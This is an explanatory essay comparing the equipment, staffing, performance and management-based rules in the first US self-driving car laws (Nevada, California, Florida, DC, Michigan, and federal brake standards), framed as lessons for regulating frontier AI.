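# Equipment rules and performance standards in the first self-driving car laws, and what they suggest for frontier AI

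## What is the difference between a rule about equipment and a rule about results?

In 2011 Nevada passed the first US law written for self-driving cars, and California and a few other jurisdictions followed. These laws required a test car to have a switch to turn the automation off, a data recorder, and a trained driver behind the wheel. They also imposed broader duties, such as obeying traffic law. Some later laws define how safe a vehicle must be and leave more of the engineering to the manufacturer.

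Legislators now face a similar choice over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They can require developers to use specific safeguards or to achieve a specific result. The self-driving car laws go back about fifteen years, long enough to see what became of each kind of rule.

### Three kinds of rule

A prescriptive rule specifies the equipment, person or procedure a company must use. A performance standard specifies the result and lets the company choose how to achieve it. For example, an emissions limit requires a factory to keep its emissions below a certain level, by any method. A management-based rule requires a company to plan for, document and control its own risks, without specifying the means or the result.

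Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, has written much of the work on these distinctions. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) sorted rules by the stage of a company's work at which government intervenes. Prescriptive rules, which they call technology-based, govern what the company does. Performance standards govern the results, and management-based rules govern the planning beforehand. One of their examples of management-based rules is a set that the US Department of Agriculture issued in 1996. Under these rules, a meat processor has to list the hazards at every stage of production, find the points where it can control them, set a limit for each point and write down what it will do when something exceeds that limit. Inspectors may read the plan and the records and take their own samples, but the company picks the limits.

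Which type works best depends largely on what the regulator can find out. In Coglianese and Lazer's framework, a performance standard is workable if the government can measure the result at a reasonable cost. If companies are alike and their technology is stable, a regulator can find one good method and require it everywhere. The case for a management-based rule is strongest when neither condition holds, because companies know more about their own hazards than the government does.

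Self-driving cars in 2011 look like that last case. The technology was changing fast, and a few test cars could not yield a meaningful crash rate. An equipment list was a poor fit under this framework. However, design rules may be preferable when the risk is high and existing technology works well, according to one point from a Harvard workshop with officials from a dozen government agencies, summarised in *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Nash, 2003). For cars, the existing technology was a licensed human at the wheel.

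The general preference for performance standards should be treated with caution. Several people at the workshop thought these standards were better in the vast majority of situations, but the organisers searched the literature, asked around and found no systematic study comparing their effects with those of other approaches. More than a decade later, *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, 2017) still described the reasons for supporting them as largely theoretical.

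### Levels, domains and safe stops

Nearly every driving law uses a few terms from engineering. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels of automation, from 0 to 5. At Levels 1 and 2, a person still drives, with help. Levels 3 to 5 involve an automated driving system, the hardware and software that do the whole task of driving, at least under some conditions.

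Levels 3 and 4 differ in who deals with a failure. At Level 3 a person must be ready to take over when the system signals, or when a part of the car obviously fails, such as a tyre. At Level 4 the system handles its own failures and anyone aboard is a passenger. A Level 5 system can also drive anywhere, and in any conditions, that a typically skilled human could.

Systems at Levels 3 and 4 work only inside an operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and hours they were designed for. SAE International gives the example of a vehicle confined to a single military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. A system can therefore have a high level even if its driving task is easy. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks, for example, have run at Level 4 for decades.

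When a vehicle cannot or should not continue its trip, the aim is to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. At Level 3 the human is normally responsible for reaching this state, while at Levels 4 and 5 the system can do it alone. The definition covers both pulling off the road and stopping in the current lane. SAE's document defines terms and imposes no requirements, so any safety threshold has to come from a law that uses those terms.

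### One aim, written four ways

Suppose a legislature wants to ensure that a car does not endanger anyone when its automation fails. It could write that aim into law in at least four ways. The wordings below are illustrations, and the failure rate is invented, though Nevada's early rules did require a switch and an alarm.

| Form | Possible wording | What an inspector checks | What the regulator must know first |
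|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment rule | The car must have a switch that turns the automation off and an alarm that sounds when it fails | That both are there and both work | Which failures matter, and that a switch and an alarm are the right remedy for them |
| Staffing rule | A trained driver must sit in the driver's seat whenever the automation is on | The licence, the training record, the occupied seat | That a person who is only watching can notice a failure and act in time |
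| Performance standard | After a failure, the car must reach a safe stop in all but 1 in 10,000 cases | Test results, or records of real failures | What rate is tolerable, what counts as a safe stop, and how to measure either |
| Management-based rule | The company must write, follow and update a plan for finding and controlling failures | The plan, the records, and whether staff do what the plan requires | What a good plan contains, and enough engineering to recognise a bad one |

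A company could satisfy any of these and still put a dangerous car on the road.

An equipment rule may not protect against failures its drafters did not foresee. If the software misreads a scene without detecting its own mistake, the alarm won't sound. If the alarm sounds half a second before impact, nobody will have time to use the switch. Inspections are quick and give clear results, which is the main appeal of prescriptive rules, but a pass shows only that the parts work. People at the Harvard workshop said such rules could be a "fig leaf", because the level of safety behind them may be unknown and even unexamined.

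An equipment rule also assumes a certain level of automation. In SAE's scheme, a Level 3 system disengages immediately when the user asks. A Level 4 system may delay, which makes sense because the person pressing the button may have been asleep. A law requiring every car to disengage immediately would suit Level 3 systems but could make Level 4 systems less safe.

The **staffing rule** is also prescriptive, because it requires a person just as the equipment rule requires a part. A company can hire a qualified driver and keep perfect training records, and the driver can still be looking at a phone when the automation fails. The driver's attention protects people, but checking that a licensed driver is in the seat does not measure it.

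The **performance standard** comes closest to the aim and is much the hardest to verify. Take the invented figure of one bad stop in 10,000 failures. Suppose the trials are independent and every stop in the test goes well. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below the limit, the inspector needs a number of trials *n* large enough that

(1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ ≤ 0.05,

which works out at about 30,000. That means 30,000 automation failures without a single bad stop, and a major software update could put the whole count in doubt. No company will accumulate that many real failures in a small test fleet, so it has to stage them on a track or simulate them. Coglianese and Nash describe the general problem: regulators can measure smoke from a chimney, but for rare and catastrophic events they have to rely on predictions. One participant worried about "legitimate self-delusion", in which a company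 reads its own model in a flattering light without quite lying.

Some companies lie about meeting a standard. Coglianese's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (The Regulatory Review, 2017) cites Volkswagen, which evaded US limits on nitrogen oxides for seven years. The harder cases involve no fraud. US regulators first tested air bags with dummies the size of an average adult man, and air bags that passed turned out to create extra risk for children and smaller adults. A safe-stop standard could cause similar problems. If it requires only a stable, stopped state, a car that stops in a fast lane would meet it, even though stopping there is dangerous. The company could also raise its rate of safe stops by logging thousands of trivial faults that are easy to stop from, which would hide the few serious ones in the average.

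With a **management-based rule**, the regulator doesn't have to guess which equipment is needed or measure rare events. Its weakness is that a company may not follow its plan. Coglianese and Lazer describe a Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals under which a state-authorised planner must certify each company's plan for reducing their use, but the company doesn't have to carry it out. US rules on chemical accidents are stricter, requiring companies to certify their operating procedures every year and audit their compliance every three years. Even then, a company might follow a plan that overlooks the most dangerous failure, and the agency may lack the staff to notice. Safety cases, the structured arguments for safety that some later driving laws require, are a management-based approach and have the same problem.

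### The labels mark a scale

Few real rules are purely about equipment or purely about results. "A red button on the dashboard" and "an accessible switch" are both equipment rules, but the first leaves the engineer almost nothing to decide. The second leaves open the switch's shape and position, so the company and the inspector can disagree about whether a particular switch is accessible. A rule that "the driver must be able to turn the automation off within one second without looking away from the road" is a performance standard, though for one part and not for the whole car.

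Rules about results also vary in how specific they are. Coglianese and Nash compare two rules about plants beside a railway. One requires the railway to keep vegetation from becoming a fire hazard or blocking the view, and the other requires it to keep vegetation at least three feet from the track. Both specify a result, but the first gives both the railway and the inspector more discretion. Some companies dislike that discretion because they would rather know exactly what the rule requires.

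Many rules combine the two. US regulators, for example, require train cars to have sections that absorb the force of a crash, and also set how much force those sections must absorb in a test. A legislature can also add an equivalency clause to an equipment rule, which lets a company leave out the named part if it can show that something else works as well. This looks like an easy precaution for a technology that changes quickly, but it brings back the problem of measurement, because someone has to decide what counts as working equally well.

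The National Academies' 2018 *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* describes a second scale, which measures how close a rule's target is to the harm that prompted the rule. A braking requirement targets one link in the chain that leads to a crash, while a duty to avoid accidents targets the crash itself. "Obey traffic law" is closer to the duty to avoid accidents. Because it names no equipment, it applies equally to a prototype with a driver and a taxi without one, and new technology cannot make it obsolete as it can a rule requiring a switch.

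Nobody can fully test whether a car meets a rule about results, such as a requirement to obey traffic law, before the car goes into use. Traffic law covers every road and situation, and parts of it require judgement, such as what speed is reasonable in heavy rain. A regulator can test a sample of situations in advance, but much of the enforcement has to wait for a violation. The National Academies committee gives reasons to doubt that penalties after a violation are enough. Companies may believe they won't have an accident, bankruptcy may limit what they would pay, and a penalty comes too late where one failure could be catastrophic.

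The committee also found the usual terms unreliable, so a rule's wording is a better guide to its type than its label. Some professionals say "performance-based" when they mean a required management programme, and people often use "prescriptive" as an insult.

### Who may write which rule

In the United States, the choice of rule also depends on which government is writing it. *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, guidance from the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes how responsibilities are divided: the federal government regulates the design and performance of vehicles, while states license drivers, register vehicles, make and enforce traffic law, and regulate insurance and liability.

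Federal law pushes vehicle standards toward testable results. The U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* requires each Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard to be practicable, meet a safety need and be "stated in objective terms". Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet these standards. Once a federal standard is in effect, a state may not apply its own standard to the same aspect of a vehicle's performance unless the two are identical, though it may demand more of vehicles it buys for itself. Meeting a federal standard does not protect a manufacturer from common-law liability.

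A state that requires a trained driver in the seat is therefore doing what states usually do, but a rule requiring a switch comes closer to federal authority and could be preempted if a federal standard later covers the same aspect of performance. The federal agency would be the natural body to set a national safe-stop standard, if it could find an objective test. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025) found no consensus on how to evaluate these technologies. As of July 2026, the Trump administration was still developing requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

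## What did the first laws require of companies testing self-driving cars?

Nevada's law started with a request from Google. In April 2011 David Goldwater, representing the company, urged the Nevada Assembly Committee on Transportation to get the law "in front of this kind of technology". His argument was mostly economic, according to the committee's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Assembly Committee on Transportation* (2011). He told members that a state with early rules would be more likely to attract engineers and factories, and that Google wanted no grants or special tax breaks.

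Goldwater also described cars that would arrive empty, take a person to work and leave to collect someone else. One member asked about sending children to their grandmother's house in one. Another asked who should set the insurance requirements, and whether the state would run the tests or only permit them. Nobody spoke against the bill, AB 511, which also covered parking for electric cars.

Google may not have needed permission to test its self-driving cars. Ryan Calo (2011), in *Nevada Bill Would Pave The Road To Autonomous Cars*, argued that a self-driving car should already be lawful where no law forbids it, and that the bill would remove any doubt. The law would also give the state a chance to attach conditions.

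AB 511 passed the assembly by 36 votes to 6 and the senate by 20 to 1, according to LegiScan's *NV AB511* (2011), and became law in June 2011. It contained very little about engineering. One section, now *NRS 482A.100* (2013) in the Nevada Revised Statutes, required the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to write rules that set insurance requirements and "minimum safety standards", provided for testing, and restricted tests to specified areas. The legislature left the content of the safety standards to the department.

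The most technology-specific part of the act was its definition of a self-driving car. It described a car that used "artificial intelligence, sensors and global positioning system coordinates" to drive itself, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada authorizes driverless cars (like the ones at Google)* (2011). Read literally, this would exclude a car that found its position without satellites. The Nevada Department of Motor Vehicles' first draft of its rules, *Proposed Regulation of the Department of Motor Vehicles* (2011), replaced the satellite reference with "other technology".

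### What a company needed to test in Nevada

Nevada's final rules, Regulation R084-11, took effect on 1 March 2012, and the state later repealed them. The Nevada Department of Motor Vehicles' *Adopted Regulation of the Department of Motor Vehicles* (2012) sets different requirements for a licence to test self-driving cars and the certificate needed to sell them.

To get a testing licence, a company had to affirm that each car had three pieces of equipment. The first was a recorder, separate from any other recorder the law required, that saved the automated system's sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision. The company had to keep this data for three years. The second was a disengage switch that was easy to reach and unlikely to distract the operator from the road. This switch, often called a kill switch, handed control to the operator without cutting the car's power. The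 third was an alert that told the operator to take over if the system detected a failure.

The company also had to affirm that the technology did not impair any federally regulated safety feature and that the car was safe to operate on Nevada's highways. It made all of these statements "to the best of the applicant's knowledge and belief". The regulation did not require the department to inspect each car, and it did not define "safe".

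Other parts of the application needed proof. The company had to show that its cars had together driven at least 10,000 miles in automated mode, which one car averaging 30 miles per hour could do in about 330 hours. It also had to show enough driving in different weather, on different types of road and at different times of day to demonstrate safety in those conditions, but the regulation did not set a number for this. The regulation also did not limit how many crashes the cars could have had during the 10,000 miles, or how often a person could have taken over.

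The company then had to demonstrate its technology to the department, which could approve or reject it. The regulation set no pass mark for the demonstration.

Nevada allowed testing only in approved areas. A company proposed the areas and had to satisfy the department that its cars could drive in the conditions there while obeying traffic law. The company had to meet this performance standard before its first test on a public road. The permission resembled an operational design domain because it covered particular places and conditions. The operator had to carry a certificate listing the approved areas and hand it to a police officer on request.

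Two people had to be in the car during every test unless the department agreed otherwise in advance. Both needed a driving licence, training in how to operate the car, and instruction in what it could and could not do, and both had to watch for faults. They were early safety drivers, trained people who monitor the automation and take over when needed. The 2011 draft would have put one in the driver's seat and the other in the front passenger seat. The final version was still a staffing rule but left the layout of the car more open, requiring only that the operator sit where they could take complete control of the steering, throttle and brakes.

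A company had to post a bond or cash deposit that depended on the size of its fleet: $1 million for up to five cars, $2 million for six to ten, and $3 million for more than ten. The draft had set a flat $1 million. Even $1 million was far above the state's ordinary minimum for liability insurance, which the draft gave as $15,000 for the injury or death of one person. Test cars also needed ordinary insurance.

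Once testing began, the company had to report any crash, and any traffic citation an operator received, within 10 business days. The department could suspend or revoke the licence if it had reasonable cause to believe the technology was unsafe on the highways, even without finding an equipment fault such as a missing switch or a broken recorder.

### What a car needed before anyone could sell it

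The certificate required for sale makes it hard to treat Nevada's rules as only a hardware list, though the switch and the recorder are their most concrete and memorable parts.

Before a dealer could offer a self-driving car, the manufacturer or a state-licensed private facility had to certify the car's technology. To get a licence, a facility had to prove its expertise and post a $500,000 bond. The certificate covered the same recorder, switch and alert as the testing licence, plus an indicator inside the car that showed when the automation was on. If the car needed an operator aboard, that person had to be able to take control in several ways, including by using the brake, accelerator and steering wheel.

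The certificate also had to confirm that the car could obey Nevada's traffic laws. The regulation did not specify how to test this, and a manufacturer could certify its own cars.

The rule on failures covered both equipment and results. After an alert, the technology had to require the operator to take control or, if the operator was unable to do so or was not in the car, move the car safely out of traffic and stop. The requirement to move out of traffic was stricter than SAE's minimal risk condition, which a car can reach by stopping in its lane.

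The final wording was stronger than the 2011 draft in one way, because the draft required only a safe stop and did not mention leaving traffic. But it may have been weaker in another, because the draft required both the alert and the ability to stop, whereas the final version joined the two options with "or". A manufacturer whose car always needed an operator could argue that asking the operator to take over was enough. If so, the law would not have required the car to stop safely when the operator had fainted.

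The regulation also let owners use a car with nobody inside if its certificate confirmed that it could drive without an operator aboard. The law treated the person who started the automation as the driver, wherever that person was, so someone could still receive a traffic ticket. The draft had instead given the technology itself the rights and duties of a driver when the car didn't need a human one.

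Nevada normally required two trained people aboard a car being tested, but a finished car offered for sale might need none. That is reasonable if testing shows that the car is ready, but a manufacturer could decide for itself when the evidence was good enough to issue the certificate. The rules for sale had no immediate effect because the technology was not yet on the market. The department planned to set up the testing programme before the certification programme.

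### Why Nevada wrote its rules this way

The department explained many of its choices in an informational statement attached to the regulation. AB 511 required it to set minimum safety standards, but the department admitted that it lacked the expertise to write technical safety tests and described its regulation as a set of administrative rules.

Some companies that had tested vehicles for decades under structured programmes had asked the state to write similar requirements into the regulation. The department declined, but planned to put more specific testing guidelines into its internal policies later.

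The department's lack of expertise probably explains many of the requirements for a testing licence. Staff at a motor vehicle department can check a mileage record, a bond and a driving licence, and they can watch a demonstration, but judging whether software will recognise a cyclist at dusk takes different technical knowledge. The statement noted that companies would drive the 10,000 miles in another state or at a test facility, but it did not explain why the department chose that number. It also gave no reason for requiring the disengage switch and reported no objection to it.

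The recorder requirement has the clearest history. Police and insurers asked for it to help establish what happened in a crash. Some carmakers objected that it would conflict with federal rules on event data recorders, which many cars already carried, and would affect how those recorders were designed. The department replied that it wanted a physically separate system, and once it explained this to NHTSA, the federal agency no longer had a concern.

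The department let companies use cameras, lasers, radar or an electronic written report to capture the recorder's data. After a public hearing in February 2012, it required companies to keep the data for three years instead of two, and clarified that nobody had to modify a federally regulated recorder. Some insurers worried about how they would extract the data, but the department left that to the courts, the federal government and the industry.

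The recorder's specification did not match its purpose. The statement described a device to show whether the automation had been on at any time in the last 30 seconds. The regulation required sensor data, which could reveal much more about what the car had detected. But it did not list what the data had to include, so one compliant recorder could be much more useful to a crash investigator than another.

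Some carmakers also wanted an exemption because their vehicles already had to meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. The department answered that no federal standards for self-driving vehicles existed, so meeting the current ones was not enough to justify one. Manufacturers also wanted protection from liability if another company added automation to their cars. The department declined and left the issue to product liability law.

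The department received written comments from the Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers, Global Automakers, the parts supplier DENSO, Google, the insurers State Farm and USAA, the Property Casualty Insurers Association of America, and Ralph Ong, a member of the public from Caltech. Its list includes no consumer or road safety group. Twelve people attended the final hearing across two sites, and seven testified. Insurance Journal's *Nevada Approves Regulations For Self-Driving Cars* (2012) reported that carmakers, insurers and police had vetted the rules before a legislative commission approved them that month.

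The statement is the department's own account, and it attributes most objections to "some" manufacturers without naming them. It is good evidence of why the department acted but weaker evidence of what each company wanted.

### California separated testing from public use

California's governor signed SB 1298 on 25 September 2012, after the state senate approved the final version 33 to 0, according to the California Legislature's *Complete Bill History* (2012). Google and the Motor and Equipment Manufacturers Association supported the bill. As of that August, the Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers, Global Automakers and a group called Consumer Alert opposed it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *Bill Analysis* (2012). They were concerned about liability for cars that others had converted and about how much consumer data the technology might collect.

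California's *SB 1298* (2012) set three main conditions for testing. Only the manufacturer's employees, contractors or drivers it designated could operate the car. A licensed driver had to sit in the driver's seat, monitor the car and be able to take over immediately. The manufacturer also needed $5 million of insurance, a bond of that size or proof that it could insure itself.

California required a disengage switch, a failure alert and a recorder only when a manufacturer applied to put cars into public use, not for testing. The act did not explain why, but its opening findings suggest a reason. The legislature found that companies had already operated these cars safely on the state's roads, and it wanted to avoid interrupting them. The staffing and insurance rules for testing would have disrupted existing tests less than a new list of required equipment.

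The equipment required for public use closely matched Nevada's, and the wording on the recorder was almost identical. Manufacturers had to certify that the car had an accessible way to turn the automation on and off, an indicator and a failure alert. The operator had to be able to take control through the brake, accelerator or steering wheel. If the operator did not respond to the alert, the car had to be able to come to a complete stop, but it didn't have to leave traffic first. As in Nevada, the act presented this as an alternative to requiring the operator to take control.

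Manufacturers also had to certify that the automated technology met the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. No federal standard for automated technology existed, so this requirement set no performance level for it. A manufacturer could show that the car's brakes met a federal standard, but there was no such standard for the software that controlled braking. The act allowed California's DMV to set its own testing, equipment and performance standards for the technology.

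The department had to approve an application for public use if the manufacturer followed the rules and satisfied it that the cars were "safe to operate on public roads", which left the department a broad judgement to make. Like Nevada, California planned from the start for cars that could drive with nobody inside. For these cars, the department could add requirements or insist on a driver. It also had to notify the legislature, and approval could not take effect until at least 180 days after the application.

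The department wrote the testing rules first. They took effect on 16 September 2014, according to the California Code of Regulations (2014), and Autoblog's *No sleeping in your autonomous car, warns California* (2014) reprinted them in full. They covered the driver in much more detail than Nevada's rules had. A test driver needed three years with a licence, no more than one violation point, and no at-fault crash that had injured or killed anyone. Anyone convicted of driving under the influence in the previous ten years could not be a test driver.

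Each manufacturer also had to run a training programme and send the department an outline of it. The programme had to include practice in recovering from hazardous situations and instruction behind the wheel from an experienced driver. It also had to match less mature technology with more experienced drivers. The manufacturer designed the course and certified that its drivers had completed it, which makes this partly a management-based rule.

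California required a manufacturer to test its cars under controlled conditions that simulated, as closely as practicable, the roads where it planned to use them, and to reasonably determine that the cars were safe to test there. It set no minimum mileage. Compliance with Nevada's 10,000-mile minimum was easy to check, but it was weak evidence of how well the cars drove. California's rule addressed safety more directly, though it relied on the manufacturer's judgement.

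The biggest addition was reporting. Manufacturers had to report within 10 days any crash that caused injury, death or property damage. They also had to report disengagements every year. The rules defined a disengagement as switching off the automation because the system detected a failure, or because safety required the driver to take control immediately. Each annual report had to give monthly totals, the type of road, the circumstances, the number of automated miles, and how long the driver took to assume control after an alert. Nevada required reports only of crashes and citations.

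Like Nevada, California could revoke a permit on broad safety grounds, in its case if something the manufacturer or its staff did or failed to do made testing an "unreasonable risk to the public". The rules also excluded motorcycles and any vehicle with a weight rating of 10,001 pounds or more. A manufacturer could not sell a used test car to an ordinary buyer, but it could transfer the car to another company with a testing permit, have it dismantled, or give it to a museum or an educational or research institution.

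### The provisions compared

The table compares the main provisions in Nevada's 2012 regulation with those in SB 1298 and California's 2014 testing rules. The last column covers only what SB 1298 required for public use, before the department wrote more detailed rules.

| Provision | Kind | Nevada, to test | Nevada, to sell | California, to test | California, public use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
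| Accessible disengage switch | Equipment | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recorder for 30 seconds before a collision | Equipment | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Alert when the system detects a failure | Equipment | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Indicator that automation is on | Equipment | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Takeover by brake, accelerator or steering wheel | Equipment | No | If the car needs an operator aboard | No | Yes |
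| People in the car | Staffing | Two, unless the department agrees otherwise | None, if the certificate allows it | One, in the driver's seat | Department may require a driver |
| Driver's qualifications | Staffing | Licence and training | Licence with a special endorsement | Good driving record and training course | Left to the department |
| Earlier driving | Experience | 10,000 automated miles, plus varied conditions | None | Controlled tests, with no set mileage | Tests on public roads |
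| Demonstration to the department | Experience | Yes | No | No | No |
| Crash reports | Reporting | Within 10 business days | No | Within 10 days | No |
| Traffic citation reports | Reporting | Within 10 business days | No | No | No |
| Disengagement reports | Reporting | No | No | Every year | No |
| Car can obey traffic law | Result | Yes, in each approved area | Yes | No, but the test driver must obey it | Not listed separately |
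| Car can stop if nobody takes over | Result | No | Yes, after leaving traffic | No | Yes |
| Car is safe for public roads | Result | Company affirms it | No separate statement | Company determines it | Department must be satisfied |

Some provisions fit their category only loosely. The ability to stop is a result, but both states wrote it as part of a rule about failure alerts. A demonstration gives evidence about current performance as well as experience. The table omits bonds and insurance, which help pay for harm after a crash and fit none of the five categories.

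Neither state set a number for the results that both required. They did not say how often a car could break traffic law or how reliably it had to stop. The rules gave precise numbers for things that were easier to count, such as miles, seconds of data, people in the car and dollars.

### Florida and the District of Columbia

Florida's law took effect on 1 July 2012, before California had passed its own. The Florida House of Representatives' *An act relating to vehicles with autonomous technology* (2012) required self-driving cars registered in the state to be capable of obeying traffic law and to have an accessible way to turn off the automation, an indicator showing when it was on, and an alert if it failed. Florida did not require a data recorder, a minimum number of test miles or the ability to stop if nobody took over.

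For tests on public roads, Florida's act required a human operator in the car who could monitor it and intervene, but did not specify which seat. The company also needed $5 million of insurance or an equivalent. Outside testing, anyone with a valid driving licence could operate a self-driving car, and the law treated the person who started the automation as its operator even if that person was elsewhere. Unlike Nevada, Florida did not require a special licence endorsement or a certificate that the car could drive without an operator aboard.

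The District of Columbia's *Autonomous Vehicle Act of 2012* (Council of the District of Columbia, 2012) was shorter still. Every self-driving car, whether or not a company was testing it, had to have a manual override that a driver could use at any time, have a licensed driver in the control seat ready to take over, and be capable of obeying traffic law. The act took effect in April 2013.

The District also had an unusual limit on the age of converted cars. A company could add automation only to a vehicle from model year 2009 or later, or one built within four years of the conversion, whichever limit was stricter. The two limits were roughly the same in 2013, but by 2020 a company would have needed a car from about 2016. The act gave no reason for the rule. Newer cars may have had better brakes and electronics, but the rule was based on age rather than the condition of those parts, so it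 would have excluded a well-maintained older car while allowing a badly maintained newer one.

Under both laws, if another company converted a car, the original manufacturer was not liable for any defect the conversion caused. Nevada's department had refused to give carmakers this protection.

### Federal advice and Michigan's law in 2013

In May 2013 NHTSA published its first policy statement on automated vehicles. The statement, which was not binding, advised states not to allow self-driving cars on public roads except for testing. If a state did allow wider use, NHTSA recommended requiring a licensed driver in the driver's seat, ready to take control. Nevada and Florida had already provided for cars with no one inside.

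NHTSA also thought it was too early for detailed technical standards, whether federal or state, and advised against setting them. It still recommended conditions for testing similar to Nevada's, including driver training, evidence of earlier testing, limits on where and in what conditions a car could drive, and reports to the state. It also recommended that test cars give the driver a safe and simple way to take back control, detect and record malfunctions, and keep federally required safety features working.

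Michigan already let vehicle manufacturers obtain special plates for road tests, as the Senate Fiscal Agency's *Automated Motor Vehicles* (2014) explained. In December 2013, the Michigan Legislature's *Act No. 231* (2013) extended this to companies that made automated systems and to "upfitters", which installed them in other firms' cars. Technology companies such as Google could now test without being carmakers.

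Michigan required a person to be in the car during a test to monitor it and intervene. WFNT's *Snyder Signs Bills Allowing Driverless Vehicles in Michigan* described this as requiring someone in the driver's seat, but the section itself referred separately to the individual operating the car and the individual present in it (Michigan Legislature, 2013). Both needed a US driving licence. A companion act protected the original manufacturers of converted cars from liability, as Florida and the District had done.

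Many later state laws drew on these early models, and a handful copied California's almost word for word, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *California Prepares Driverless Testing Regulations for the Next Wave of AVs*. The centre described the first wave of laws as presuming that a human would be behind the wheel. That was broadly true of testing, but laws in Nevada, Florida and California all allowed for a car without a human driver.

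## What happened to switches, steering wheels and pedals when cars no longer had drivers?

In May 2014 Google unveiled a two-seat prototype with no steering wheel, accelerator or brake pedal. It had one button to start the trip and another to stop it. California's testing rules, which took effect that September, required a driver who could take over immediately, so Google fitted the prototypes with a removable steering wheel and pedals before testing them on the state's public roads in 2015. Texas had no such rule, and in October 2015 Steve Mahan, a blind man, rode alone through Austin in a prototype with no steering wheel or pedals.

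### California's draft and Google's objection

On 16 December 2015 California's DMV published draft rules for public use of self-driving cars. They would have required a licensed driver in the car who could take over, and the controls for doing so. The draft excluded cars that could drive with nobody inside, which the department planned to address later, once manufacturers had more experience. The department had some reason for starting with cars that had drivers, since SB 1298 itself listed takeover by brake, accelerator or steering wheel, and there was hardly any evidence from cars in which nobody could take over.

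Google said it was gravely disappointed. It argued that the draft would shut out people who could not drive, though they perhaps had the most to gain from the technology. It also thought controls could make its cars less safe, because passengers might use them to override the software.

Manual controls let a passenger correct the automation's mistakes, but they also let a passenger override a correct decision or hit a pedal by accident. Whether they make a car safer overall depends on how well the automation drives, so requiring them can make sense for an early prototype and become harmful as the automation improves. In 2015 nobody had enough evidence to show whether manual controls would make Google's car safer or more dangerous.

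California's department dropped the requirement in a revised draft in autumn 2016, and its final rules took effect on 2 April 2018. They allowed cars with nobody inside if the manufacturer kept a communication link to a remote operator and the car could reach a minimal risk condition. A car without manual controls also had to meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards or have an exemption from them, so federal rules could still block it.

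### Whether software can be the driver

Google had meanwhile asked NHTSA how the federal standards applied to a car that no human could drive. The standards define the driver as the occupant sitting immediately behind the steering control, and nobody in Google's car fitted that description.

NHTSA's chief counsel replied on 4 February 2016, seven weeks after California published its draft. The agency would treat the self-driving system as the driver for many provisions. This was narrower than the general federal acceptance of software as a driver that the press reported. For example, if a standard required a warning to be visible to the driver, software could receive the warning as an electronic signal. But NHTSA had no test to confirm that the software had received it, and without a test a manufacturer could not readily certify the car.

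Reinterpretation did not solve the brake pedal problem. The standard called for a foot control, which software could not use, so Google would need an exemption or a change to the rule.

Google never put the prototype into commercial service. Its self-driving project, renamed Waymo, retired the design in 2017 and focused on converted minivans that kept their steering wheels and pedals. A converted car could meet the federal standards with nobody in the driver's seat, because the standards required the pedal but did not specify who had to use it.

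### Nevada's rewrite

Nevada had required a disengage switch on every test car since 2012, but a 2017 bill, AB 69, narrowed that requirement. The current law, the Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 482A*, sorts cars by SAE level. A Level 3 car must have an easily accessible way to turn the automation on and off, an indicator that shows when it is on, and an alert for failures. A "fully autonomous" car, meaning Level 4 or 5, needs none of these, but it must be able to reach a minimal risk condition if a failure leaves the system unable to drive.

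Under this section, the duty to fit a switch depends on the car's level, not on whether a person is aboard. A company testing a Level 4 car with a safety driver therefore does not have to fit one. Level 3 cars still need a human operator who can take immediate control.

The new requirement for Level 4 and 5 cars is a performance standard, but a loose one. The law describes a minimal risk condition as a "reasonably safe state", which may include a complete stop. It drops the 2012 requirement that the car leave traffic before stopping, and it sets no success rate. It also covers only failures that leave the system unable to drive, not mistakes the software doesn't detect.

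AB 69 also limited who could add requirements. The department once had to write minimum safety standards, but it may now adopt regulations only if they "do not impose additional requirements" on testing and operation. Local governments cannot regulate the technology either. Nevada replaced the requirement for an outdated part with a required result and also restricted the department's powers, so the department cannot make that result stricter without going back to the legislature.

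The department then repealed much of its 2012 code. According to the Nevada Administrative Code, one section took effect on 1 March 2012, changed in June 2016 and ended on 8 March 2019, with AB 69 given as the authority.

Nevada will not register a self-driving car unless it carries the federal certification label, on which the manufacturer states whether the car meets federal standards. A company could therefore run a car in Nevada with nobody inside, but federal rules still governed whether it could remove the pedals.

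### A pedal and a stopping distance

The federal brake standard combines equipment requirements and performance tests in one rule. Its stated purpose is to ensure "safe braking performance under normal and emergency driving conditions", according to *Standard No. 135; Light vehicle brake systems* in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations. The "Equipment requirements" section says that a foot control must activate the service brakes, which are the ones used in ordinary driving. Separate sections set out the performance tests.

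In the main test, a car travelling at 100 kilometres per hour must stop within 70 metres. For cars too slow to reach that speed, the limit in metres is

*S* = 0.10*V* + 0.0060*V*²,

where *V* is the test speed in kilometres per hour. The first term allows for the short delay while the brakes build up force, and the second covers the braking itself. At 100 kilometres per hour the two terms come to 10 and 60 metres. Nothing in the formula depends on who or what applies the brakes.

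Even so, the performance part of the standard depended partly on a driver. It measures stopping distance from the moment force reaches the brake control, which never happens in a car without a pedal. A substitute starting point has to be chosen carefully, because a car at the test speed covers 2.8 metres in a tenth of a second. Starting the measurement that much later would make the test about 4% easier to pass.

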